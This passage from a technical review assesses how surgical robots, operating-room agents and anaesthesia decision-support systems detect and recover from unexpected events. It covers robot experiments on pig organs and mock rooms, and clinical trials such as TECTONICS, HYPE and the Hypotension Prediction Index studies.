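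The researchers compared this with putting the text of the rule in the prompt of the same vision-language model, Gemma 4 26B. The test used about 24,000 images with violations, and 10,000 difficult images without violations to measure false alarms.

| Domain | Rule as text in the prompt (F1) | Rule as a program (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Food hygiene | 45.4 | 84.4 |
| Construction safety | 78.6 | 86.4 |
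| Social-media content | 26.6 | 69.0 |
| Advertising | 57.1 | 74.9 |

The average gain was 26.8 points, though the best competing method also gained 17. For the social-media rules, the share of false violations fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. The prompted model tended to report a violation when an image contained something alarming, such as blood, whether or not the image broke the rule. That tendency would be a serious problem in an operating room, where blood is common.

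Any estimate of how far this carries over to surgery is a guess. Food hygiene and construction safety, probably the closest of the four, showed gains of 39 and 8 points. The program also needs reliable vision. Performance dropped by 30% when the researchers removed the checks on how objects relate to each other, and judging whether a cup is inside the sterile field depends on such a relation. Vision models trained on ordinary photographs may do this poorly among drapes, cables and people in identical gowns.

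One practical advantage of written programs over fine-tuning is that they can be updated without retraining. When British advertising rules on gambling became stricter in 2022, the researchers recompiled the new rule, and the system's classification of a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot changed from acceptable to unacceptable. A hospital could update a revised sterility policy in the same way, and staff could read the new conditions before they took effect.

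The benefit is narrower for unexpected events. Kim, Kwack and colleagues acknowledge that the system covers only what the rule covers and cannot reason by analogy from earlier cases, as an experienced nurse would. Rules can get a model to report a hazard that somebody has already thought of. For other hazards, the model would still need the general question too, which leads to misses and false alarms.

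## Robot experiments on models, animal tissue and mock operating rooms

Robot experiments can test whether a machine detects that an action has failed and recovers. A robot has to continue from the situation its mistake created, whereas a model's wrong answer to one written case doesn't affect the next. If a robot drops a needle, for example, every later step of its plan still depends on the needle being in the gripper.

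Researchers have tried to achieve this with written rules, behaviour learned from demonstrations, and a language model that chooses among programmed skills. Nearly all the tests used training toys, organs from dead pigs or rooms without people, so they provide little evidence about emergencies in patients. However, they show in some detail how each kind of system recovers and which failures it would miss.

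### A planner built from written rules

In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) automated a common training exercise for surgeons. Two arms of a da Vinci robot adapted for research must put coloured rings on pegs of the same colour. Each arm reaches only part of the board, so the arms have to pass some rings between them. Some rings start on the wrong peg, and some pegs are already occupied.

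Most earlier programs for such tasks followed a fixed sequence of steps. Ginesi and colleagues instead used answer-set programming to describe the task and let a solver find the sequence. Their program contains six actions, each with a precondition and an effect. For example, an arm must be at a ring to grasp it, and afterwards the ring is in the gripper. Three constraints apply throughout: an arm can't grasp with a closed gripper, carry off a ring before lifting it from its peg, or put a ring on an occupied peg. The solver searches for the shortest sequence of actions that puts every reachable ring on its own peg.

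In one demonstration, other rings occupied the coloured pegs, so the robot first had to put a ring temporarily on a spare grey peg. The solver found this extra step, which nobody had programmed, because each move was allowed and together the moves led to the goal.

This matters for accidents that combine familiar elements in a new way, such as the case in which a surgeon stapled a catheter into an airway. A constraint against stapling an airway with anything inside it would cover that case even if nobody had foreseen it, but the system would still have to detect that something was there.

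Planning took 0.11 to 0.13 seconds in the three demonstrated scenarios and 1.8 seconds in the hardest case, where all four rings had to change hands. Adding a preference for the nearest ring raised the hardest case to 8.6 seconds. These times are acceptable for moving rings, but an operation involves many more objects and possible actions, and a torn artery may not leave time for a long search.

The system is a hybrid, because the arm movements come from demonstrations by three people. Each movement follows the equation

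$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = K(g - x) - Dv - K(g - x_0)s + K f(s)$$

Here *x* is the gripper's position, *v* its velocity, *x*₀ its starting point and *g* its goal. The constants *K* and *D* work like a spring and a brake, and *τ* sets the speed. The function *f* gives the movement the shape people demonstrated. During the movement, *s* falls from 1 towards 0 and the last two terms fade with it, so the gripper settles at the goal whatever shape it learned. The goal can also move, so if someone nudges a ring, the arm follows it without a new plan from the solver.

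### Failures on the list and off it

Larger disturbances do need a new plan. A situation-awareness module turns images from a depth camera into facts for the solver, such as "the red ring is on the grey peg". During each movement it also checks for particular failures:

| Movement | Failures the module checks for |
|---|---|
| To a ring | The camera software cannot find the ring |
| To a peg | The ring has fallen, or the peg is occupied |
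| To the handover point | The ring has fallen |

When the module detects one of these, it interrupts the movement, updates the facts, requests a new plan and reports the reason to a human supervisor. In one demonstration, the gripper failed to grasp the yellow ring, and the robot went back for it. In another, it recovered from a failed handover.

Ginesi and colleagues demonstrate these recoveries but give no success rates, so the system's recovery rate is unknown. They report that the small scale of the set-up and the lighting sometimes caused vision errors.

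They also did not test failures missing from the list, but their published algorithms are clear enough to work out what would probably happen. The camera software detects rings of only four colours. If someone left a purple ring on the red peg, the software would not detect it, and under the closed-world assumption the solver would treat the peg as free. The robot would then try to put the red ring there. The check for an occupied peg would not help, because it depends on the same camera software.

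The module also locates the pegs only once, at the start, and assumes they don't move. If someone bumps the board, the robot will release the next ring where the peg used to be. The ring will then be where the program expects a ring on its peg to be, so the program may well count the step as a success.

If the camera can no longer find a ring, the supervisor gets a message. But the goal covers only reachable rings, so the robot can finish the others and treat the task as complete. That would be a serious error if the lost object were a needle in a patient's abdomen.

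If the solver finds no possible action, it returns "Unsatisfiable" and produces no plan. This is much safer than what happened with the purple ring or the bumped board, because the supervisor at least learns that the robot needs help.

### Learned recovery on pig gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used learned models for both planning and movement. Their robot, from Johns Hopkins University and its partners, performs the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the duct and cuts it, then does the same with the artery. This takes 17 steps, including the returns to a starting position for a new clip or tool.

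According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), a high-level model produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The flag determines which instruction goes to the low-level model, which turns it into movements. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

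The robot learned to recover from staged mistakes. Demonstrators put the instruments in bad positions, such as those just after a missed grasp, and then showed how to get out of them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training data, reports about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 demonstrations of recoveries, using 34 pig organs.

Kim, Chen and colleagues then tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training. It completed all eight procedures without human intervention. ZME Science reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure. In one case, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and the high-level model redirected it to one. The robot also corrected itself when the applier overshot its target or the grasper missed the gallbladder.

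Recovery is essential in a procedure this long. If each of 17 steps succeeded 98% of the time and a single failure ended the attempt, only about 71% of procedures would finish. A robot that needs six corrections per procedure would probably finish far fewer procedures without them.

Until the clip closes or the scissors cut, a corrective instruction doesn't have to be exactly right, because a wrong nudge usually does little harm and another can follow it.

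Success on all eight organs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%. The organs were also easier to work on than a patient's. For the training data, people had already dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible, and a third robot arm and a rack held it in place. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct, branched or was otherwise abnormal. If they selected the test organs the same way, the trials left out some of the anatomy most likely to surprise a surgeon.

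### What the red dye tested

The researchers also changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dye, which changed how the gallbladder and surrounding tissue looked. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* calls these changes "unexpected detours" and says that the robot performed flawlessly. The training data did not include the dye, so this is evidence that the robot tolerates some distribution shift.

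Passing the dye test is not evidence that the robot can respond to bleeding. The right response to dye on a dead organ is to carry on as before, so a robot that ignored colour altogether would pass. When blood spreads during a real operation, the surgeon may have to stop and find the source. A robot that had learned to disregard red stains might do worse at this than one that had been confused by the dye.

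The published examples of recovery are similarly limited. They all involve an instrument in the wrong place, the kind of error the demonstrators had staged. A clip slipping off a duct or a tear in the artery would require different actions, and the 17 training tasks include no demonstration of repairing a vessel. SRT-H has a less explicit list of failures than the ring-moving robot, but its recovery data still reflect what its developers expected to go wrong.

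### Fewer cameras and live animals

Later work gives some idea of how much the result depends on the set-up. SRT-H normally uses cameras on the instruments' wrists as well as the endoscope. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) includes results from a version with only the endoscope. It succeeded in seven of nine single-step trials, failing once at placing the third clip and once at cutting the duct. Nine trials are too few to measure how much performance drops without the wrist cameras, but at that failure rate, very few attempts at all 17 steps would succeed.

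Robots have also begun to operate on living animals under learned control. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes another system, which removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits using an electrically heated cutting tool. The surgeon placed the instruments and could take over at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the system which phase the operation was in, so a person was still doing part of the comprehension. Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

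In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the left arm in an awkward configuration, and a safety check on the joint limits stopped the robot before the learned model could act. Like the simple monitors that engineers put around learned components, the check required no information about the animal or its appendix, and it could prevent a bad movement but not complete the operation.

### A language model with written success conditions

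*ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to plan the actions of a humanoid robot that clears up an operating room after the patient and staff have left. A camera on the wall and another on the robot's head supply a shared list of objects with their positions and sizes, which the model uses to choose the robot's next action.

It can choose from five programmed skills. "Observe" looks for an object and "Explore" walks around to search for it. The other three have written success conditions:

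- "Navigate" succeeds if the robot ends up within 0.85 metres of its target.
- "Pick" succeeds if the gripper stops before it is fully closed, which indicates that something is between the fingers.
- "Place" succeeds if the object is within the horizontal outline of its destination when the gripper lets go.

When a skill fails, the language model receives the updated list and the history of what the robot has tried, and decides what to do. The prompt also contains much of the recovery method, such as instructions to repeat a missed grasp and to change the approach after the same failure has happened twice. It also defines the bottles left on the tables as rubbish and specifies that the glove box and reflex hammer must stay. ActOR therefore combines written instructions with the language model's decisions, so its success is only partly evidence about the model's own reasoning.

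The success conditions have gaps like those in the ring-moving system. "Pick" confirms that the gripper is holding something, but not that it is holding the right thing. If the lid of the waste bin is closed, a bottle released on top of it is within the bin's outline, so "Place" reports success. The updated list might show that the bottle is on the bin instead of in it, but the language model is prompted to declare a task complete as soon as its final skill reports success.

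### Injected faults

Zhang and colleagues tested the system in digital copies of two real operating rooms. Each test had 60 trials: 20 of fetching one bottle, 20 of collecting two, and 20 of finding and disposing of used items. They compared the full system with a version that had the same planner and skills but stopped at the first reported failure.

Without injected faults, the version that stopped succeeded in 46.7% of trials and the full system in 83.3%. The first figure is low because the individual skills are unreliable. Moving one bottle takes four skills and moving two takes eight. If each skill worked 90% of the time, about 66% of single-bottle trials and 43% of two-bottle trials would succeed without recovery, fairly close to the observed rates of 70% and 35%.

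The researchers then gave each trial one fault. Overall success was 8.3% without recovery and 51.7% with it, but the type of fault made a considerable difference:

| Injected fault | Stops at first failure | Retries and replans |
|---|---|---|
| Robot halts 1 to 2 metres short of the target | 2 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Target moves at least 0.5 metres | 3 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| First grasp is 5 to 8 centimetres off | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

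The first fault is the most interesting for situation awareness because "Navigate" wrongly reported success. The planner could detect the problem only from later evidence, such as a failed grasp, but the robot still completed 15 of 24 trials. The misleading gauge on the burned breathing tube was a more serious example of the same problem.

Only five of 18 trials with the off-centre grasp succeeded, although it should have been the easiest fault to recover from. The robot detected it directly, the right response was to try again, and the second attempt had no added error. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the failures, but the first attempt may have knocked the bottle over or pushed it out of reach. Whatever the cause, diagnosing the fault correctly was not enough when the robot lacked the physical skill to correct it.

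The comparison may also overstate the planner's benefit. The system without recovery had to stop at its first failure, so its 8.3% is close to zero by design. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison removed retrying and replanning together. A fixed loop that repeated each failed skill twice, without using a language model for recovery, might have achieved a good part of the gain, especially for the failed grasps. The experiment shows that feedback helps a great deal, but without testing such a loop, it does not show how much of the benefit comes from learned reasoning.

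### From the simulated room to the physical one

In a physical mock operating room, the robot had to find one bottle and put it in the biohazard bin. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 85%. In a few more tests, the researchers moved the bin or added a bottle while the robot was working. The robot adapted in some of them, but the researchers do not report how many runs failed.

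Five of the six failures in the main test began when the vision-language model missed the bottle or mistook something else for it. The sixth was a grasp that failed again on the retry. The language model had little chance of correcting the perception errors because it plans from the vision model's list of objects. If the bottle is missing from that list, a better planner would have no more information to use.

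Perception failures were much rarer in simulation. In the most similar simulated test, where at least one target was out of the robot's own view at the start, the full system failed because of perception in one of 60 trials, compared with five of 20 in the physical room. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated camera used the same software and had some artificial noise, but real bottles in real light were evidently harder to recognise.

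Johns Hopkins nevertheless has good reasons to start with simulated rooms. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports a talk by Mathias Unberath, one of ActOR's developers. His group builds a three-dimensional copy of a room from recorded observations, tests the software there under many variations, and then runs a selected version on the physical robot. Unberath argued that precision and repeatability are central when a machine carries out a fixed plan, but that a machine that chooses its own actions also needs testing across the range of situations where it will make those choices. Simulation makes this practical because researchers can repeat a trial hundreds of times without booking a room or interrupting care.

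People still introduce the variations. Zhang and colleagues injected three kinds of fault, each at most once per trial, and gave their robot up to 30 minutes to move one or two bottles. A simulated room can produce some surprises by itself, such as a bottle that rolls after a clumsy grasp, but it will contain a closed lid or a spill only if somebody adds one.

Simulating tissue is harder, because soft organs stretch and tear in complicated ways. Instead of programming the physics, Zbinden and colleagues trained a video model to generate what the endoscope would show after each movement of the robot. They first checked it on sewing tasks with a practice pad. They tested three robot policies, each at two stages of training, in the generated video and on the real robot. The success rates in the two settings were correlated (0.72, where 1 would be perfect), so the simulator is useful for choosing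 which policy to test next. But it overestimated success by 14 percentage points on average. In some videos, a needle that the gripper had missed snapped into place anyway.

The cause was partly a shortage of failures in the training data. When the researchers trained the simulator on successful attempts alone, it overestimated success by 33 points. Their gallbladder simulator may have the same bias, because the SRT-H recordings behind it contain successes and recoveries but no attempts that ended in failure. SRT-H succeeded in eight of nine trials in that simulator, against seven on the real robot, but nine trials are too few to reveal a bias of the size found with the needles. A simulator trained on few failures will tend to overestimate success, which makes it least reliable for studying unexpected events.

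### Rules and learned reasoning on the same disturbances

None of these experiments tested a rule-based planner and a learned planner with the same disturbances. The ring-moving robot has no reported success rate, SRT-H worked on different objects with different tools, and both arms of ActOR's comparison used the same language model. SRT-H's 100% and ActOR's 51.7% are not comparable, because SRT-H was tested on eight prepared organs and ActOR in 60 deliberately sabotaged trials.

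*Feedback Matters* (2025) comes closest. It tested two kinds of autonomous dissection, one of them based on planning, on the same task of cutting a thin layer of tissue free. Both performed poorly without feedback, and repeating the whole cut three times without checking the result helped only a little. When the system located the strands still attached and directed the robot to cut them, both methods succeeded much more often. The benefit of checking the result in this task fits what happened with ActOR. However, the disturbances were ordinary incomplete cuts, and a person marked the initial goal of each dissection.

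ActOR would be a convenient basis for the missing experiment. Its skills already have written success conditions, and researchers could write preconditions for them as Ginesi and colleagues did. An answer-set planner, a language model and a fixed retry loop could then be given the same list of objects and tested on the same faults. The answer-set planner would probably do about as well as the language model on the three faults that Zhang and colleagues injected, because each fault eventually shows up as a failed skill or a changed position, and the sensible responses are easy to write down. The language model's advantage, if it has one, should appear with a fault like the closed lid. Its training text covers lids, whereas someone would have to add them to the answer-set planner's program. For a fair test, the researchers would have to let the language model look in the bin before it reports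 success.

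## Clinical trials of warning and decision-support systems

Unlike the models and robots in the tests above, some simpler systems have affected patients' care, because a hospital can add a warning display to an operating room without changing who gives the drugs or holds the instruments. Researchers have compared thousands of patients treated with and without such systems.

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to receive the system or not, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In an observational comparison, clinicians choose whether to use it, and the groups may differ in other ways. Both kinds of study can measure the process of care, such as how long blood pressure stayed low, or patient outcomes, such as kidney damage or death. A system that improves the process of care doesn't necessarily improve patient outcomes.

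### AlertWatch, a display with written rules

*Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* (2018) describes AlertWatch, which collects about 250 pieces of information on each patient from the monitors, the anaesthetic record, laboratory results and the medical history. Tremper, Mace and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the company that sells the display, modelled it on the main screen of a modern airliner. AlertWatch shows drawings of the organs, with a heart that beats at the patient's heart rate. Green, yellow and red indicate normal, marginal and abnormal values, and an orange outline marks an organ that was already diseased.

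The display also has 54 written alerts. Here are four of the rules:

- If the mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) is below 55 mmHg, three falling tones sound. After a total of ten minutes below 55, a message stays on the screen for the rest of the operation.
- If the ventilator's breaths reach 10 ml per kilogram of ideal body weight, the display recommends 6 to 8.
- If the last blood glucose was above 200 mg/dl, the display suggests measuring it again, then giving insulin if it is still high, and then another measurement an hour later.
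- If the records show that the patient has gained a lot of fluid, but pressure readings indicate a nearly empty heart and the last red-cell measurement is over 30 minutes old, the display warns of possible unrecognised blood loss.

The first rule is an ordinary threshold alarm that also takes earlier readings into account. The last rule is closer to comprehension because it depends on a contradiction. The heart would be full if the fluid were still in the blood vessels, but it isn't, so the patient may be bleeding somewhere nobody has looked.

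Some of the inputs record what staff intended. AlertWatch estimates the depth of anaesthesia partly from the infusions staff have documented, so if a pump fails or a drip comes loose, the display may overestimate how deeply the patient is asleep. To address this, Tremper and colleagues added an alert that suggests a brain monitor or nitrous oxide when a patient has received a muscle relaxant and is getting anaesthetic only by infusion.

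In one week at Michigan, the system produced 5,970 text alerts in 1,755 operations. Of these alerts, 1,568 were reminders about documentation and billing. There were 314 alerts of the most urgent kind, which sounded a tone or paged the anaesthetist, or about one for every six operations. Low blood pressure accounted for 303 of them. These figures don't show how many alerts were correct or useful.

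### What changed when anaesthetists used it

Sachin Kheterpal and colleagues at Michigan compared the records of 26,769 patients over six years. According to Medical Xpress' *Intra-op decision support system improves process measures* (2018), the experimental group consisted of 7,954 patients whose anaesthetists used AlertWatch for at least 75% of the operation. Patients in one control group had operations in the same period, but their anaesthetists used AlertWatch for less of the operation or not at all. Patients in the other control group had operations before the hospital introduced the system.

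Large breaths, above 10 ml per kilogram, occurred in 28% of operations with AlertWatch and 37% of control operations. Patients in the AlertWatch group also received slightly less intravenous fluid, and their hospital charges were about 5% lower. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future*, a review, reports a median of one minute of low blood pressure in each group. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant, which mainly shows how small an effect a study of this size can detect. The researchers found no improvement in complications or length of stay.

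The improvement in ventilation is believable because the display shows the recommended volume and the anaesthetist only has to turn a dial. But anaesthetists who kept the display open for most of the operation may have been more careful anyway. Medical Xpress notes that one of the researchers had financial ties to the company.

Daniel Sessler of the Cleveland Clinic, in an editorial quoted in *Decision support systems may improve quality of patient surgical care* from IHPI, the University of Michigan's health-policy institute, wrote that decision-support systems may easily include a hundred or more alerts, some of them unhelpful. He argued that most systems and alerts should be formally tested, as drugs are. A study of the whole display can't test individual alerts, because the benefit of a ventilation alert could hide the harm from a transfusion alert.

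Tests of narrower rules have had mixed results. *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care*, a systematic review, includes several studies of Smart Anesthesia Messenger, a rule-based system at the University of Washington. In one, gaps of more than 15 minutes between blood-pressure measurements fell from 15.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 operations, but the frequency of shorter gaps hardly changed. In another, episodes of low blood pressure during a high dose of anaesthetic gas fell only from 2.9% to 2.4%.

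In a randomised trial summarised by the trade magazine OR Manager, 1,598 patients had an extra alert for severely low blood pressure and 1,567 did not. Blood pressure took a median of one minute to return to normal in both groups. The anaesthetists had presumably already noticed the drop, since their ordinary monitors displayed it. Extra alerts probably help more with things people forget, such as an overdue measurement, than with things they are already watching.

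### TECTONICS and the control tower

The largest trial combined alerts with monitoring by additional clinicians. Researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis set up a room called the Anesthesiology Control Tower, where an anaesthetist and at least one other staff member followed many operations on screens. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, about an earlier trial of the tower, explains that staff there would filter the alerts and pass on only the important ones, to limit alarm fatigue in the operating room.

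A modified version of AlertWatch supplied the tower's rule-based alerts. Machine-learning models, described in *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System*, forecast each patient's risk of various complications. Clinicians in the tower then decided which patients to review, which alerts to silence and when to contact the operating room by phone or message.

The trial, called TECTONICS, ran from July 2019 to January 2023 and compared this support with usual care. Each day, a computer randomly assigned every operating room to one or the other. King, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, report on 71,927 patients:

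| Outcome | Tower support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |
| Delirium, in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |

Process measures such as low blood pressure, temperature and blood sugar did not improve significantly either.

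This is good evidence that the tower, as the hospital ran it, made little difference to the average patient, but weaker evidence about the alerts themselves, because they affected few patients. Tower staff reviewed about a third of the patients assigned to support and contacted the operating room about an alert for only 6.5%. In a sample of these contacts, the anaesthetists followed the advice about half the time.

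Suppose the patients with alerts were three times as likely to die as the average patient, and the alerts halved their risk. Deaths in the whole group would fall by only about 10%, for a relative risk of 0.90, which is within the trial's interval. King and colleagues could therefore have missed a large benefit to the patients who needed help.

Care in the usual-care group may also have improved. Many of the hospital's anaesthetists took turns working in the tower, and those who got repeated messages about blood sugar in one operating room may have managed it better in the next. The hospital also had close supervision and specialised staff, so a hospital with fewer senior anaesthetists might benefit more.

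The trial can't separate the contributions of the rules, the models and the people. The models mostly helped the staff choose which patients to review, so even excellent forecasts might have had no effect on a patient whose anaesthetist ignored the advice.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

AlertWatch sounds its alarm when blood pressure is already low. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a learned model made by Edwards Lifesciences, is designed to give a warning before the pressure falls. It is the most thoroughly tested example of machine projection in the operating room.

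The model requires a continuous recording of blood pressure, usually from a thin catheter in an artery at the wrist. Each heartbeat produces a wave whose shape depends on how strongly the heart contracts, how full it is and how stiff or relaxed the arteries are. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* reports that the model analyses 23 features of this wave, and *Hypotension Prediction Index and Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension* reports that it also uses the patient's age, height and weight. Its output is a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning that hypotension is more likely. According to *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, hypotension is usually defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute, and the model can warn of it up to 15 minutes ahead.

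Health Data Management's *Machine learning predicts dangerously low blood pressure during surgery* reported that a model predicted 84% of such events 15 minutes ahead. It also mentioned that Maxime Cannesson, one of the researchers, was a consultant to Edwards.

Hypotension in this sense is common. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* cites studies in which 65% to 90% of patients had at least one episode during non-cardiac surgery. The index is therefore much easier to train and test than a detector of gas embolism, since even a small trial contains many events. It also means that most of what the index predicts is a familiar side effect of anaesthesia and hardly unexpected.

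### HYPE and later trials

HYPE, the first randomised trial of the index, enrolled 60 patients in Amsterdam who were having planned non-cardiac surgery and needed an arterial catheter regardless of the trial. For half of them, clinicians used the index with guidance on diagnosing the cause of an impending drop in blood pressure and a protocol for treating it. The other half received standard care.

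The main result was the time-weighted average of hypotension, which combines how far the pressure fell below 65 with how long it stayed there:

$$\text{time-weighted hypotension} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \max(0,\ 65 - P(t))\,dt$$

Here *P* is the mean arterial pressure and *T* is the length of the operation. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, Ahmed, Othman and colleagues (2025) give medians of 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it. In a four-hour operation, 0.44 mmHg corresponds to about 21 minutes at a pressure of 60 mmHg, and 0.10 mmHg to about five minutes at that pressure.

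That is a large reduction, and Ahmed and colleagues consider HYPE the strongest evidence in their review of 21 studies, though they note that it was a preliminary trial at a single centre. The clinicians knew which patients had the index, which could have made them more attentive. CTSNet's *A Machine Learning Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* mentions that two patients died in the control group and none in the index group. With about 30 patients in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

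A later trial at the Cleveland Clinic did not confirm the benefit. Edwards funded the trial, according to its protocol, Cleveland Clinic's *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index* (2018). In the results, published in 2020, median time-weighted hypotension among 214 patients was 0.14 mmHg both with and without the index. The control patients in Cleveland had much less hypotension than those in Amsterdam, which left less room for improvement.

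*Acumen hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* reports a larger study, with 485 patients at 11 sites. Patients in the main analysis spent an average of nine minutes below 65 mmHg, compared with 25 minutes for earlier patients in a registry. The comparison was not randomised, because everyone in the study had the index. The study also used its own monitors, and their readings may differ from the pressures recorded in the registry.

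Smaller randomised trials have generally reported less hypotension with predictive monitoring. Akbari, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, found shorter, fewer and milder episodes of hypotension during major operations on the face, mouth and throat. *Year in Review 2025*, a review of research in cardiac anaesthesia, describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues of 150 patients having lung surgery. Patients monitored with the index had less hypotension, but five of 75 developed acute kidney injury, compared with three of 71 in the control group. The trial was far too small to show whether the index affects the kidneys.

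It is also uncertain how much preventing hypotension helps patients. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* cites a randomised trial in which keeping blood pressure within 10% of the patient's normal value reduced organ damage. However, *Effectiveness of hypotension prediction index software in reducing intraoperative hypotension* cites a large cohort in which heart and kidney injury were more closely associated with patients' condition before surgery than with their blood pressure during it. Some patients have low blood pressure because they are already ill, and raising it won't cure the illness.

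### Would a simple threshold do as well?

Blood pressure falling to 60 mmHg usually passes through 70 first, so an alarm set at, say, 72 mmHg would also give some warning, without any machine learning. Critics of the index argue that it does little more than such an alarm, and that its published accuracy came partly from how its developers selected their data.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued in 2022 that the developers had left out the cases in which a prediction is hardest and most useful. The developers took their examples of impending hypotension from the minutes before blood pressure dropped below 65 mmHg, and their uneventful examples only from periods when it stayed above 75. They excluded periods when the pressure hovered around 70 and then recovered.

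An invented example shows how much this can matter. Hypotension follows 100 of 1,000 moments during surgery. The pressure is between 65 and 75 at all 100 of those moments and at 300 of the 900 uneventful ones. At the other 600, it is above 75.

| Alarm below 75 mmHg | All 1,000 moments | Without uneventful moments at 65–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 300 | 0 |
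| Specificity | 67% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 100% |

After the selection, a trivial rule appears perfect, and a learned model tested on the same data would look just as good. If developers also train the model on these data, which contain no counterexamples, it will learn that any pressure below 75 means trouble and may end up as a complicated version of that threshold.

Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, describe the earlier validation studies as debated and ask whether clinicians could use the index and mean arterial pressure interchangeably. They compare the two on the time between the alarm and the event, the positive predictive value and the share of events missed. These criteria have to be considered together because raising the pressure threshold from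 70 to 75 mmHg gives earlier warnings and misses fewer events, but also produces more false alarms. The index is better only if it improves on the best pressure threshold in one criterion without doing worse in the others.

The selection of training data that critics point to can't explain the results of the randomised trials, because those trials measured what happened to patients. The arterial pressure wave also contains information that the mean pressure leaves out, so the index could in principle rise while the mean pressure is still 80 mmHg.

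But a favourable trial doesn't show that the learned part of the system caused the benefit. Patients in HYPE got the prediction, the diagnostic guidance and the treatment protocol together. A protocol that began treatment at a pressure of 72 mmHg might have reduced hypotension as much. Better information can also help without prediction. *A Randomized Trial of Continuous Noninvasive Blood Pressure Monitoring During Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari, Khanna and colleagues, 2018) found that continuous monitoring alone nearly halved the amount of hypotension, but called the clinical importance uncertain.

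A trial with three groups could settle whether the index works better than a threshold. One group would receive standard care. The other two would receive the same treatment protocol, triggered in one group by the index and in the other by a threshold set to give about as many alarms as the index. If patients in these two groups did equally well, hospitals could use the threshold, which is free and which anyone can check.

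### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Unlike the systems described so far, which leave the response to a clinician, a closed-loop anaesthesia system acts by itself. The usual kind measures the depth of anaesthesia and adjusts a pump that delivers propofol, the drug that keeps the patient asleep. The measurement is often the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 computed from the signals of electrodes on the forehead. The normal target during surgery is 40 to 60.

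*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a multicentre randomised trial of a closed-loop anaesthesia system by Puri and colleagues. The system kept patients in the target range for 81.4% of the time under anaesthesia, compared with 55.3% when anaesthetists adjusted the pump by hand. The percentage of time in range also varied less between patients with the closed-loop system, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points compared with 25.0 under manual control.

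These figures are impressive for a narrow task. A controller can make small corrections all day without the lapses in attention and interruptions that affect clinicians. However, the trial judged the controller by the same reading it was designed to keep in range. If muscle activity in the forehead raises that reading, the controller may give more propofol to a patient who is already deeply asleep, and the time in range will still look good.

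How a closed loop responds to an unexpected event depends on how the event changes that one number. If the drip comes out of the vein, the reading will rise and the controller will speed up the pump, which sends more propofol into the bedding. If severe bleeding reduces blood flow to the brain, the reading will probably fall and the controller will give less propofol. Reducing the dose is roughly the right response, although the controller has no information about the bleeding. But it may delay the diagnosis by removing one of the signs that something is wrong.

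### A six-centre comparison with anaesthetists

Chen and colleagues also tested their own hybrid system, which only makes recommendations. Neural networks suggest changes to the propofol infusion, and written rules set safety limits. The researchers ran the system on old records from 1,008 patients at six hospitals in China and compared its recommendations with what the anaesthetists had done. The study was not a clinical trial, as no patient was treated on the system's advice.

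A recommendation counted as agreement if it fell within a five-minute window around the anaesthetist's action:

| Drug | Changes or doses by anaesthetists | Recommended by the system | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 5,996 | 5,463 | 91.1% |
| Urapidil (lowers blood pressure) | 460 | 1,509 | 29.8% |
| Ephedrine (raises blood pressure) | 132 | 481 | 17.4% |
| Atropine (speeds up the heart) | 99 | 172 | 22.1% |
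| Esmolol (slows the heart) | 7 | 5 | 71.4% |

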